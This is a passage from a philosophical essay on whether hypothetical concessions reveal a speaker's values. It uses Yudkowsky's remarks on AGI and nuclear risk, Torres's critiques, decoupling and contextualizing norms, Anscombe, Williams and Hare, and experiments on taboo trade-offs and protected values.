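But he does not say in his answer whether the people in the scenario consent. One reader of the transplant case thought the doctor should tell the traveller how many lives he could save and let him decide. Someone might accept humanity's sacrifice if it were voluntary but refuse to kill a single person who objected. Unless Faggella's question settled the point, a listener cannot tell whether Yudkowsky would override people's refusal.

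### Threats and preferences

A willingness to accept terrible losses may also be part of a threat. A government can threaten nuclear retaliation while dreading it, because it hopes to prevent an attack. The defender of Yudkowsky's Twitter answer on nuclear deaths pointed out that a country concerned only with the number of survivors would not fire back at incoming missiles, since doing so would make a nuclear winter more likely. States still commit to firing back, but this does not show that they prefer a world in which both sides have fired to one in which only one side has.

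The critic in that exchange thought Yudkowsky had stated a preference, not made a threat, and the wording of the Twitter answer supports this. Yudkowsky said only how many survivors would be enough, not what anyone would do if a laboratory built AGI. He also deleted the answer, and a threat deters only people who know about it.

Another participant suspected that Yudkowsky might have a reason to hide his true preferences. A threat is less credible if the person making it admits that he would rather not carry it out, so an advocate of deterrence might pretend to be more willing than he is. The critic answered that governments would carry out the policy, so the threat's credibility didn't depend on Yudkowsky, and had little sense that Yudkowsky was holding back his real views. The airstrike passage in TIME is harder to read as only a statement of preference, because Yudkowsky wanted governments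 to announce what they would attack so that nobody would build it.

The preference in the Twitter answer resembles an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He held that the difference between peace and the death of 99% of humanity is much smaller than the difference between the death of 99% and the death of everyone, because only the death of everyone ends all future value. Yudkowsky set his limit in a similar place, at the point where humanity could no longer recover. Torres puts the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist at 150 to 40,000 people. Even at the upper end, Yudkowsky's limit would allow 99.9995% of the eight billion people then alive to die, although he wanted more survivors than the bare minimum.

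The concession gives the critic good evidence that Yudkowsky cares enormously about humanity's long-term prospects, but much weaker evidence that he cares little about the billions who would die, because he expected AGI to kill them too.

### Objections and replies

Some readers objected that Alexander's scenarios change too much. In one, he takes up Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. An atheist might answer that God could prefer honest doubters. Alexander then asks the atheist to imagine an infallible being who announces that either God does not exist or the Catholics are right about everything. One reader noted that singling out Catholicism from all similarly complex stories would take a great deal of evidence, so the announcement itself gives the atheist new grounds for belief. If she would convert in that world, she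 may be responding to the evidence rather than revealing a hidden wish to bargain with God.

A guarantee that the successors will be kind and conscious changes the situation just as much, because it removes the doubts that make Yudkowsky oppose building superintelligence now. Someone who thinks that concessions reveal priorities can reply that the guarantee is meant to remove those doubts, so that Yudkowsky's answer shows what he ultimately wants. This is a good reply as long as the listener takes those doubts into account again before deciding what Yudkowsky wants people to do today.

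Another reader did not trust himself to decide whether to kill the traveller, or trust what he would become if he did. He said that a scenario that assumed these worries away would no longer include him, only a variant of him whose reactions he could predict. His objection is stronger against predictions of what someone would do than against inferences about which outcome they think is better. Yudkowsky's statement that he would make the trade sounds like a prediction, but a listener can more safely take it as a judgment about which outcome is better.

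In a response published in 2026, a critic of Torres's bioethics article complained that Torres used two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform human beings, and attributed the views of individuals to whole groups. A similar complaint applies to the Truthdig article, where Torres quotes spoken remarks only from Yudkowsky but also draws conclusions from them about Soares. Soares's own writing, such as the online answer he wrote with Yudkowsky, is better evidence about him.

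The writer also objected to starting from an imagined superintelligence, because imagination without evidence can distract people from the threats that matter. That is a reason not to base policy on such scenarios. It matters less when the goal is to learn about a speaker's values, because an imaginary being can test those as well as a real one.

The response's most relevant example is a hypothetical concession. Two philosophers, Lavazza and Vilaça, argued that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, it would be better to consider creating silicon-based successors, which could preserve some of what is valuable about human beings, than to do nothing. In a footnote, Torres objected to the sort of "digital eugenics" that their paper "explores". The writer replied that they had never advocated extinction or the replacement of humanity.

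The reply is correct. In their scenario humanity dies whether or not anyone creates successors, so preferring to create them shows that *s* is greater than zero and reveals nothing about *h*. Yudkowsky cannot use the same defence, because in his scenario humanity dies only if he accepts the trade.

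## The view that a concession commits the speaker only to a conditional

Lavazza and Vilaça's defence depended on humanity being doomed anyway in their scenario. People who make concessions often rely on a defence that applies to any scenario. On this view, someone who says "If only A or B were possible, I would choose A" has committed herself only to that conditional. She has not said that A and B are the only possibilities, or that anyone should bring A about.

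The logic of this view is sound. A conditional can be true when its condition is false, and a person can accept one while working to prevent the condition from coming true. For example, a hospital manager can say which ward she would evacuate last in a fire while installing sprinklers so that she never has to evacuate any.

People also need conditionals to examine ideas they reject. A critic of the view that doctors should simply save as many lives as possible may point out that, if it were true, the doctor in the transplant case should kill the traveller. She says this to show that the view is false. If listeners took such statements as recommendations, nobody could test a principle by following it to an unwelcome result.

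A speaker who accepts only the conditional would still have to do as she said if the condition came true, admit that she had changed her mind, or point to something the scenario left out. A listener who thinks the condition already holds can press her on this, but he cannot fairly report that she agrees it does.

### Decoupling and contextualizing

In 2018 John Nerst, a Swedish data scientist and blogger, described a difference between people that helps explain why this defence satisfies some listeners and infuriates others. He was writing about a quarrel between the podcaster Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein, which began after Harris interviewed the political scientist Charles Murray about race and IQ. The people Nerst called high-decouplers separate an idea from its context, as scientists do when they isolate a variable, while low-decouplers treat an idea's associations and implications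 as part of it. *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) traces the notion to the psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose research the blogger Sarah Constantin had summarised.

Nerst thought that novelists, journalists and politicians depend on the associations that decouplers set aside. He discussed the quarrel again in *Erisology, the study of disagreement* (2019), a Rationally Speaking podcast episode named after the field he proposed. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, he said that low-decouplers think people who set aside an idea's threatening implications lack empathy for those it threatens, while high-decouplers think people who refuse to do so are biased and cannot think straight.

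Leong (2018), in *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, recast the difference as one between conversational norms, which the same person can follow in one place and not in another. Under decoupling norms, a speaker may expect others to judge whether her claim is true apart from what it might be taken to imply. Under contextualizing norms, listeners may expect her to address some of those implications. Someone who keeps raising implications seems careless or off-topic to a decoupler, while someone who ignores them seems careless or evasive to a contextualizer. A contextualizer may therefore hear "It was only a hypothetical" as a dodge, even when a decoupler would accept it as a reasonable clarification.

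Leong asks readers to imagine data showing that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the usual rate. A decoupler wants to state this without a disclaimer and worries that compulsory disclaimers are a mild form of censorship. A contextualizer worries about stigma and thinks a disclaimer is the least a responsible speaker can offer. Leong finds both norms unreasonable when people apply them rigidly. Judging each statement in isolation would be naive when someone is using a series of true statements to destroy your group's reputation, but anyone can also dismiss an unwelcome claim by alleging a hidden agenda. Leong offers no rule for deciding between the two norms and says the choice takes wisdom.

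The biologist Richard Dawkins provoked a dispute of this kind in February 2020. He tweeted that deploring eugenics on moral grounds is different from concluding that it wouldn't work, and argued that it would because it works for cows, dogs and roses. *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (Brown, 2022) recounts how the journalist Tom Chivers used Nerst's distinction to explain the outcry. Chivers argued that "eugenics is possible" does not mean "eugenics is good". *Tom Chivers has a theory about the latest Dawkins kerfuffle* (2020) reproduces a passage in which he compared disclaimers to a magic ritual that has no power over low-decouplers, who still hear Y when a speaker says "By X, I don't mean Y".

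Dawkins's wording may have contributed too. He wrote that deploring eugenics was "one thing", which did not make clear that he deplored it himself.

An article in The New Republic attacks the journalist Jesse Singal's calls for debate about trans issues and rejects the idea that anyone can separate a claim from its context. It draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power and knowledge cannot be disentangled, and argues that people who demand an open debate often set its terms without realising it. The worry is reasonable for hypothetical questions too, because whoever writes the question decides which options exist. But this worry often favours the person who answers, since she did not choose the options, and it counts against her only if she devised the scenario herself.

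### Why policy audiences hear endorsements

In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, Ngo (2023) applied the distinction to arguments about AI policy. He thinks LessWrong and philosophical discussions of axiology follow strong decoupling norms, while policy discussions tend to follow strong contextualizing ones. In one of his examples, someone says that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, all else equal. Philosophers would not take this as support for killing old people to save children from accidents, because they assume other moral limits apply. A policy audience might take it as partial support unless the speaker added caveats. More generally, when someone says that X is worse than Y, such an audience may take them to mean that people should cause Y to avoid X.

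Ngo gives five reasons why a person might think a war better than some other outcome and still refuse to start it:

1. She may accept a side constraint against starting wars, in which case the better result does not give her permission.
2. She may worry that endorsing this war would make others more likely, including wars she opposes. Other leaders could borrow her reasoning.
3. She may have the power to start the war only because people trusted her not to. If everyone with such power used it whenever they expected a better result, nobody could safely grant it.
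4. Many people may dispute her claim that the alternative is worse. If everyone used force on the strength of disputed beliefs, they could all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Ngo calls acting alone in this situation defecting in an "epistemic prisoner's dilemma", after a game in which two players who each pursue their own advantage do worse than two who cooperate.
5. Many people may have different values from hers. Here too everyone may do better if nobody imposes their own values by force, and Ngo calls this a "moral prisoner's dilemma".

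Her reasons for deferring to people who disagree would weaken as more of them came to share her ranking, but a side constraint against starting wars might still bind her even if everyone did. This matters for Yudkowsky's proposal because he wanted governments to enforce an international agreement. A government that bombed a data centre under a widely supported treaty would not be acting alone on a disputed belief, although the country it bombed would presumably still disagree.

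Ngo also thinks discussions of international policy are in some ways more decoupled than discussions of domestic policy or personal morality. People can openly advocate widely supported military interventions, but there is a strong taboo against advocating violence by individuals, or by governments against their own citizens. He thinks this taboo is very important and urges people not to confuse lawful force with unlawful force.

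The five reasons show that a ranking does not imply an endorsement, but not that any particular speaker would withhold one. She may not accept any of the reasons, and a listener who has heard only her ranking cannot tell whether she does. Ngo concedes that, in a contextualizing setting, listeners can often reasonably take a ranking as an endorsement unless the speaker explains that she is leaving such constraints aside.

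He thinks policy audiences contextualize for both bad and good reasons. The bad reason is that politicians avoid decoupled statements because opponents can easily attack them. The good reasons are the ways people can abuse decoupling norms. They can create a stereotype by saying literally true things about unusual members of a group. They can steer a discussion towards hypotheticals that put the burden of proof on their opponents, then claim to be "just asking questions". They can also get an opponent to say something that the media will predictably misinterpret.

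In the last two abuses, the questioner can be the one acting in bad faith. Contextualizing norms can therefore protect the speaker as well as her audience, because they let her ask why she is being offered this choice before she answers.

Some readers of Ngo's post doubted that norms were the right explanation. One thought that many people cannot keep track of two claims and the relation between them, so they hear "X would imply Y" as "X and Y". Another suspected that people who seem confused by a conditional often refuse to consider its condition because they believe it is false and see no point in reasoning from it. If either reader is right, a speaker cannot solve the problem just by saying that she is speaking hypothetically.

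The readers also disagreed about which interpretation of Yudkowsky's TIME essay was the decoupled one. A defender said that people who understood deterrence would see that Yudkowsky was describing a red line. Another reader replied that the disputed words did not mention deterrence, so the defender had supplied that context himself, just as hostile readers had supplied theirs. The reply is correct about the phrase "some risk of nuclear exchange", which on its own means only a risk of unstated size.

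Ngo advises people who are used to decoupling norms to speak more carefully in public. They can still say most of what they want, but they need more words to prevent misunderstanding. Some may leave a point out because it isn't worth the effort, which he does not consider dishonest. One reader went further and argued that if you have strong reason to think an audience will hear X, and you don't want to say X, you should choose other words even if yours are the most accurate. The same reader also saw an argument against this, that a speaker is easier to understand if she uses the same language everywhere.

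How the public interprets a claim also matters, even when the interpretation is wrong. *A high decoupling failure* argues that analysts who study drug legalisation tend to imagine changing the law while holding everything else constant. Legalising a drug does not require anyone to encourage its use, but most voters treat the two questions as one, so campaigners argue for cultural approval as well as legality. If so, the analysts' forecasts may be wrong, because the campaign changes attitudes along with the law. Saying publicly that some terrible outcome would be tolerable could likewise make people more willing to tolerate it, whatever the speaker meant.

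### Repugnant cases and actual conduct

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan defends people who answer disturbing hypotheticals. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of seven beliefs and movements. They include transhumanism; effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible; and longtermism, which holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Brennan says Torres's main argument that these ideas are dangerous rests on the thought experiments their supporters enjoy. One example is Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting more people than there are atoms in the universe get dust specks in their eyes.

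Brennan replies that Torres seems to be objecting to analytic ethics in general. Philosophers in that tradition ask whether you should tell the truth to a Nazi who asks if Jews are hiding in your basement, or whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building. They argue both sides of such questions to find where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles. So even someone who defends the repugnant answer may be doing what ethicists ordinarily do.

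Brennan thinks people's behaviour is a better test. Professional ethicists mostly ignore their philosophical conclusions outside the classroom. Effective altruists and rationalists, the community that Yudkowsky founded, are unusual because they do act on some of theirs, and Brennan accepts that the danger comes from this. But Brennan argues that Torres has found little evidence of them acting on the thought experiments in question. For example, Torres criticises effective altruists for arguing that it might be right to work for an "evil" organisation and give the money away, yet 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs.

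Sam Bankman-Fried is a difficult case for this defence. He was an effective altruist who worked at Jane Street, a trading firm Torres cites as an example of an evil organisation, and later committed an enormous fraud. Brennan thinks Jane Street is useless at worst, and points out that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Their condemnation is good evidence that they disapproved of the fraud, but weaker evidence of how they would act under similar temptation.

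Many people in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means declining to follow an argument to its most extreme conclusion. They do not want to commit genocide for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Brennan thinks they are right to stop, because someone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than correct. This gives a speaker a further reason not to act on her ranking. A scenario can stipulate that she has made no mistake, but she can never be sure of that in real life. Brennan admits that it is hard to find a principled place to stop.

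Conduct is a limited test of a hypothetical concession, because a speaker who has never faced the imagined choice has had no chance to act on her answer. If she behaves decently in ordinary life, this shows that she does not confuse ordinary life with the scenario, but it leaves open what she would do if the condition came true.

Brennan defends Yudkowsky's position on nuclear risk differently, by arguing that the trade-off is reasonable. Almost anything one nuclear power does towards another could affect the risk of war, including helping Ukraine against Russia, and policymakers have weighed such risks since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan does not see how anyone could enforce one without some threat of military force. Arguing that the trade-off is reasonable is the right way to defend a policy proposal, since critics are entitled to ask about its drawbacks.

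Brennan holds Torres to the same standard. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care. The question is fair because Torres made a recommendation, though it would be unfair to conclude that Torres wants the babies to die.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum accused Torres of a more basic fault, leaving out the conditions attached to other people's claims. In an essay criticising longtermism, Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, the risk of events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's sentence began "For standard utilitarians", and according to the contributor he is not one himself. Without those opening words, his claim about what utilitarians should conclude reads as his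 own advice.

The contributor's second example is weaker. Torres quoted Bostrom's description of a catastrophe from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggested that perhaps we should view both such a catastrophe and an existential one as "unimaginably bad outcomes". The omission makes Bostrom sound more callous, but he did draw the contrast that Torres objected to, and the omitted sentence softens it only tentatively.

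The contributor also defended the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had written that saving a life in a rich country might do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country, all else being equal. The contributor replied that all else is not equal, because a donation goes further in poor countries. Beckstead had a student income of about $20,000 a year while writing the thesis that contains this claim, and he gave thousands of dollars of it to fight global poverty. This makes it hard to believe that he meant the claim as advice to neglect the poor.

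The contributor was not always careful either. One sympathetic reader pointed out that, in the reply, the contributor accused Torres of claiming all longtermists were utilitarians, when Torres had acknowledged that some denied it.

### Which context is relevant

In *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary* (2019), Zack Davis argues that people in every real conversation expect speakers to address some of the context, and that they disagree only about which parts are relevant. This contradicts defenders of the conditional view, who often speak as though listeners could choose whether to consider context.

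He relies on the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of implicature, which explains how speakers convey more than their sentences literally mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If I say I ate some of the cookies, you will conclude that I did not eat them all, because otherwise I would have said so. In another of Davis's examples, a guest asks where the washing machine is, and the host says it is by the stairs without mentioning that it is broken. The answer is true, but the guest has good reason to feel misled.

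The same true statement can be relevant in one conversation and out of place in another. Davis uses an earlier version of Leong's example, in which blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the usual rate. Della tells her aunt that she is excited about a third date with a blue-eyed man, and her aunt responds with the statistic. Davis guesses that the man's eye color might raise Della's chance of being murdered from one in a million to one in 500,000, too small a risk to be worth mentioning. But if someone asks a film-maker why so many murderers in his documentary have blue eyes, he should mention the statistic.

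Davis worries that the term "contextualizing norms" makes every demand for context sound equally legitimate, so that people can derail any discussion they dislike by asking for endless disclaimers. His objection is a reason for a listener to ask what the conversation was about before deciding what the speaker should have added. It does not settle disputes about hypothetical concessions, because he admits that he cannot say in general what makes a fact relevant.

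Suppose that in a seminar on why extinction is bad, a philosopher says, "If the only alternatives were a nuclear war with some survivors and the extinction of humanity, I would choose the war." Her colleagues are trying to work out which outcomes are worse than others. They do not need to know whether she expects to face that choice, or whether she would trust a president to make it, so they cannot infer her views on either from her silence. If she added a promise never to start a war, they would wonder why she thought they needed to hear it.

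Now suppose she says the same thing on television, when an interviewer asks her about a proposed treaty that would let governments bomb illegal data centres in nuclear-armed countries. Viewers want to know whether to support the treaty, and they will assume her answer is meant to help them decide. It helps only if extinction is a real danger without the treaty and preventing extinction justifies some risk of war. She therefore conveys both claims without asserting either. Viewers will also expect her to mention any serious objection she has to the treaty, just as the guest expects to be told if the washing machine is broken.

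She can prevent this by adding, "But I don't think we face that choice, and I would vote against this treaty." A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, as in "I ate some of the cookies, in fact all of them." Some viewers may still hear an endorsement, as Chivers warned, but anyone who then reports one is misreporting her.

If a newspaper prints her seminar remark beside a story about the treaty, readers will interpret it much as the television viewers would. In that case, the journalist has created the misleading impression and should have included the question she was answering.

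### When the defence is fair

"It was only a hypothetical" is a fair defence when a critic treats a conditional as a forecast or a plan and the speaker does not believe its condition holds. Yudkowsky could fairly say this to anyone who cited his remark to Faggella as proof that he plans to sacrifice humanity, since he denied that we face that trade-off. But it would not answer Torres's complaint that he gives our species too little weight, because that complaint is about how he ranks outcomes.

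The defence becomes an evasion when the speaker believes the condition is true. If a general says that he would strike first if war were inevitable, and says elsewhere that war is inevitable, people can fairly conclude that he would strike first. Yudkowsky's Twitter answer partly fits this case. He believed that AGI would kill everyone, though he did not say that mass deaths would prevent it. He was also publicly answering a question about how far his own proposal might go. He could fairly deny having advocated a nuclear first strike, but not that his answer had something to do with policy. The defence does not apply to the airstrike passage in TIME, which was a recommendation.

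A speaker can also use a scenario to win an argument and then refuse to defend the scenario. For example, a politician might defend a bill permitting torture by asking what you would do about a ticking bomb. His argument relies on that scenario, so if someone asks how often such bombs occur, he cannot fairly reply that it was only a thought experiment.

Some conditions are also too vague to offer much reassurance. A minister who says she would suspend elections "if it were truly necessary" has not said whether it is necessary now. But if the decision is hers, voters have good reason to ask what she would count as necessary.

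## The view that being ready to consider some trade-offs is itself telling

Some people hold that a decent person would never do certain things, and that someone who starts working out what would justify them has revealed something bad about herself, whatever she concludes. Suppose a minister says she would suspend elections "if it were truly necessary." She could have said that she would never do it and that the question insulted her. These people would care more about that than about where she thinks necessity begins.

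### Acts that a good person would not consider

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued for this view in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). If someone thinks in advance that it is an open question whether to have a court execute an innocent man, she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She was attacking the English moral philosophers who came after Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. She thought that, despite their disagreements, all of them allowed that good enough results might justify killing an innocent person, and she called this outlook consequentialism.

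She refused to argue because the Jewish and Christian ethic forbids some acts whatever the consequences, and she thought it was this strict so that fear or hope of the consequences would not tempt anyone. A person who is still willing to consider whether such an act might be right has given up that protection before any temptation arises.

Anscombe's charge applies only to someone who considers the execution "in advance". In a footnote, she says that a man who considers it when he is in the situation is "merely a normally tempted human being". When she read the paper aloud, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. She doubted that giving in would stop people who made such a demand. She also objected that the case allowed only two courses, when the government might pretend to comply and arrange for the victim to escape. So she was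 willing to think about a grim scenario, but she ruled out treating the execution as an option.

She did not object to every trade-off. She thought a man might lose his claim to a machine if destroying it would divert a flood. She also insisted that people are responsible in different ways for what they intend and what they merely foresee. Yudkowsky's three statements are not equally bad by her standard. She would clearly have excluded killing everyone to make way for better beings. It is less clear that she would have excluded an airstrike on an illegal data centre, because the government could aim only at the machines, even though it would probably kill people inside. The Twitter question about people "allowed to die" could cover either kind of act.

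Bernard Williams, another English philosopher, opposed utilitarianism but had less faith in absolute prohibitions. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) says it may be sensible to believe that no type of action is right whatever the consequences. He finds it unclear how anyone could trust a list of such actions without supernatural warrant. But he also describes a man who finds some courses of action morally unthinkable. They never enter this man's head, and he would find it dishonourable to regard them as alternatives. He may even refuse to work out what he would do in certain imaginable situations, because he thinks them too monstrous for moral reasoning to yield an answer. Williams complains that utilitarian reasoning has no such limits and applies even to the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

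Williams presents this as an outlook that a serious person might have, and does not call everyone else corrupt. His argument therefore supports only the modest inference that someone who answers a question about mass death does not regard the question as unthinkable. Yudkowsky plainly does not regard such questions as unthinkable. Whether he should is a separate matter, and Williams himself put terrible questions to his readers. In his best-known example, a botanist named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will kill one. Williams grants that killing the one may be the right answer, but he is troubled that utilitarians find it obvious and reach it so easily.

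Both philosophers also worried about how answering such questions affects people, though neither offered evidence of these effects. Anscombe had no doubt that making hypothetical decisions to do bad things in desperate circumstances predisposes people to consent to similar acts when those circumstances are absent. Williams wrote that people who get used to comparing extreme cases may come to see ordinary cases as differing from them only in degree.

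### Hare on cases that principles were not made for

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher whom Anscombe had criticised by name, answered both of them in a lecture. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as not lying or killing the innocent, which their upbringing has backed with strong feelings. They need these principles because they are often short of time and information and easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie does more good than harm. At the critical level, they choose which principles to instil and decide what to do when principles conflict. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses could do all his thinking at the critical level, but human beings cannot.

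Hare compares a moral principle to the rule that drivers should wear seat belts. Suppose belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, for example by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car. It would be silly to reject the rule because of the burning car. He thinks philosophers make a similar mistake when they attack utilitarianism with the case of a sheriff who hangs an innocent man and somehow knows nobody will find out. Well-brought-up people recoil from the hanging because they have absorbed a principle that works in common cases, and it would be surprising if they did not. Their reaction shows that they have the principle, but not that it gives the right answer in a case so unlike those it was meant for.

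If this is correct, a listener can learn little about a speaker's character from her verdict on the sheriff. In a seminar, she may accept the hanging and still be firmly disposed never to frame anyone, as Hare thinks people should be. Hare says of Jim's dilemma that Williams has shown only that decent people will reach the utilitarian conclusion "with the greatest repugnance", and he adds that a utilitarian can agree.

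*Slaves and Citizens* (2009) reports Hare's notorious argument that it could conceivably be right not to abolish slavery. To show how, he invented a country called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs the plantations for everyone's good, and poor but free people from a neighbouring island regularly ask to become slaves. Hare added that real masters would be unlikely to treat slaves humanely. Someone who heard only that he could imagine acceptable slavery would learn something true about his moral theory, but could easily misjudge which real institutions he would tolerate.

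Hare's account still gives a listener some evidence of a speaker's character, because he thinks a good person feels compunction even when she is right to break a principle. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be sure that he ought to lie but would feel guilty anyway, and he would be "a morally worse man" if he felt no guilt. He says much the same of the naval commander in the film *The Cruel Sea*, who drops depth charges on a submarine knowing that they will kill the survivors in the water. So how someone accepts a trade-off may reveal more about their character than what they accept. This makes Torres's change of Yudkowsky's "ultimately" to "happily" serious. But few people show much anguish over an event they think will never happen, so a lack of anguish in a podcast answer is weak evidence of coldness.

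Hare partly shared Anscombe's worry. He believed that novelists had damaged popular morality by depicting unusual cases, such as marriages in which fidelity makes people miserable, as if they were everyday ones. He proposed asking how often such cases occur, whereas Anscombe wanted people to stop treating certain acts as open to question.

### Weighing a child's life against money

Psychologists have tested whether people think less of someone merely for considering a trade-off. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, proposed that communities treat some values as sacred and forbid comparing them with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another. The researchers predicted that observers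 would condemn a person who thought for a long time about a taboo trade-off, even if that person ended up protecting the sacred value.

They gave each of 228 participants one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In half the versions, he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 it would cost on equipment and salaries. In the other half, he had only one liver and could give it to either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it after much thought. Participants then rated him and his decision, and the researchers combined several ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

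Outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert quickly chose to save Johnny over the money and 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs. When he instead had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, average outrage was lower if he took his time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). Which boy he saved made little difference.

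Ordinary people therefore make Anscombe's judgement too, at least about lives and money. But the experiment does not show that they object to thinking itself. Whenever Robert decided slowly, he also found the decision very difficult, which suggests that the child and the money were close in value to him. A participant could reasonably think worse of him for that. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a version in which Robert never doubted that he would save Johnny but spent a week checking whether the transplant could work.

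Communities also disagree about what is sacred. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and trades that American law forbade or restricted, such as selling votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On average, the forbidden or restricted trades provoked much more outrage than the ordinary purchases (4.48 against 2.68). They hardly bothered the libertarians, though there were only 12 in the sample, while the socialists objected more than the other groups even to the ordinary purchases. A student willing to discuss the price of a kidney would therefore shock most of this sample but seem normal to the libertarians.

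The researchers also asked students to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were keener to help if they had just read the list of taboo trades, rating their interest at about 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.4 among those who got the request first. This is some evidence against Anscombe's prediction that hypothetical cases make people more willing to do wrong. However, most of these students were recoiling from trades that other people might make, whereas Anscombe was worried about people who had decided, even hypothetically, to do wrong themselves.

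A listener's reaction can also depend on how the trade-off is described. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. Yudkowsky's answer on Twitter can be heard as a tragic choice between billions of deaths and the death of everyone. But a listener who notices mainly the phrase about "reaching the stars" may hear him weighing lives against space travel, and find it disgusting that he was prepared to answer. Even a listener who hears a tragic choice might be put off by a short reply on social media, since participants disliked Robert for choosing quickly between two children.

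### Trust in people who refuse to sacrifice

Refusing to sacrifice one person for others can also make someone seem a safer partner. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, found that people placed more trust in those who refused to kill an innocent person to save several others, as a deontologist would, than in those who were willing to. The trust was shown in social dilemma games, in which players do well by cooperating but can gain by exploiting one another. Everett and colleagues suggest that these intuitions spread through evolution because people who had them were chosen as partners more often.

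FORRT, a project that tracks replications, records one replication of this work, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and lists it as successful. But when Bostyn and two colleagues later used a wider set of dilemmas, the people who refused did not always earn more trust. So the advantage seems to depend partly on the dilemma.

In comments carried by Newswise, Pizarro said that people like those who stick to moral rules because the rules emphasise respect for others' wishes, not because they admire strictness. If so, an observer who distrusts someone for accepting a sacrifice may be worried that that person would override people who objected. The same worry applies to Yudkowsky's remark to Faggella, which left open whether the people affected would consent.

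These results support Anscombe's position less strongly than they appear to. A person who says he would not kill one to save five has still considered the question and answered it. The experiments compare one answer with another, so they test whether the content of an answer affects trust. To test the effect of being ready to consider the trade-off, researchers would have to compare someone who thinks it over and says no with someone who refuses to discuss it. Tetlock's comparison of two Roberts who both saved Johnny comes closer, though both still made a decision.

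If observers trust a person who refuses a trade-off, rightly or wrongly, she has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with her values. Pizarro described moral decisions as "valuable signals to others about our social commitments". People can send such signals without having the commitments, particularly when the question is hypothetical and they give up nothing by refusing.

### How absolute are declared absolutes?

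*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) directly examined refusals to make trade-offs. It defines a protected value as one that a person says she would not trade for any benefit, however great. In the first experiment, 50 students in Philadelphia considered 13 acts, such as dumping a factory's waste in a river, sterilising mentally disabled women, or removing dying patients' organs without consent. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could make the act acceptable. The interviewer then asked them to think of a benefit that would make it acceptable.

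Participants could think of a counterexample for about half of their absolute prohibitions, but they withdrew only about a tenth of the prohibitions. In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants had to find counterexamples for certain acts. The proportion of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those acts, but went from 46% to 47% for acts that the same people were not asked about. This too counts against the slide that Williams described, since people who had just admitted some exceptions did not start admitting others, at least within one questionnaire.

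Sometimes people kept an absolute prohibition after writing down a benefit great enough to justify breaking it. Most of the benefits they named were of the same kind as the loss, such as saving more species by letting some die out. They may have meant that nobody should sacrifice a species for money, and stated the rule more strongly than they needed to. Baron and Leshner compare this to agreeing that all apples are red without stopping to think of green ones.

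Small risks were even more effective than counterexamples. In one experiment, 49 participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might do harm, such as causing fatal allergic reactions or wiping out a wild plant. Some said that a given harm was unacceptable at any probability above zero. In 43% of those cases, they still approved the wheat when its benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance was one in ten, they approved it in fewer than 8%. In a further experiment, people also became more tolerant when the amount of harm was smaller. Participants in the first experiment may have treated one in ten million as no risk at all, but that cannot explain the second result.

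Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the wheat experiment better than the first one, in which nine out of ten prohibitions survived. The interviewer also nudged students to back down by telling them that some of their answers might not really be protected values, so a student who changed her mind may have been trying to oblige. Baron and Leshner think such challenges could help negotiators and might even serve as a kind of cognitive therapy, though Anscombe would presumably have objected that they teach people to be corrupt.

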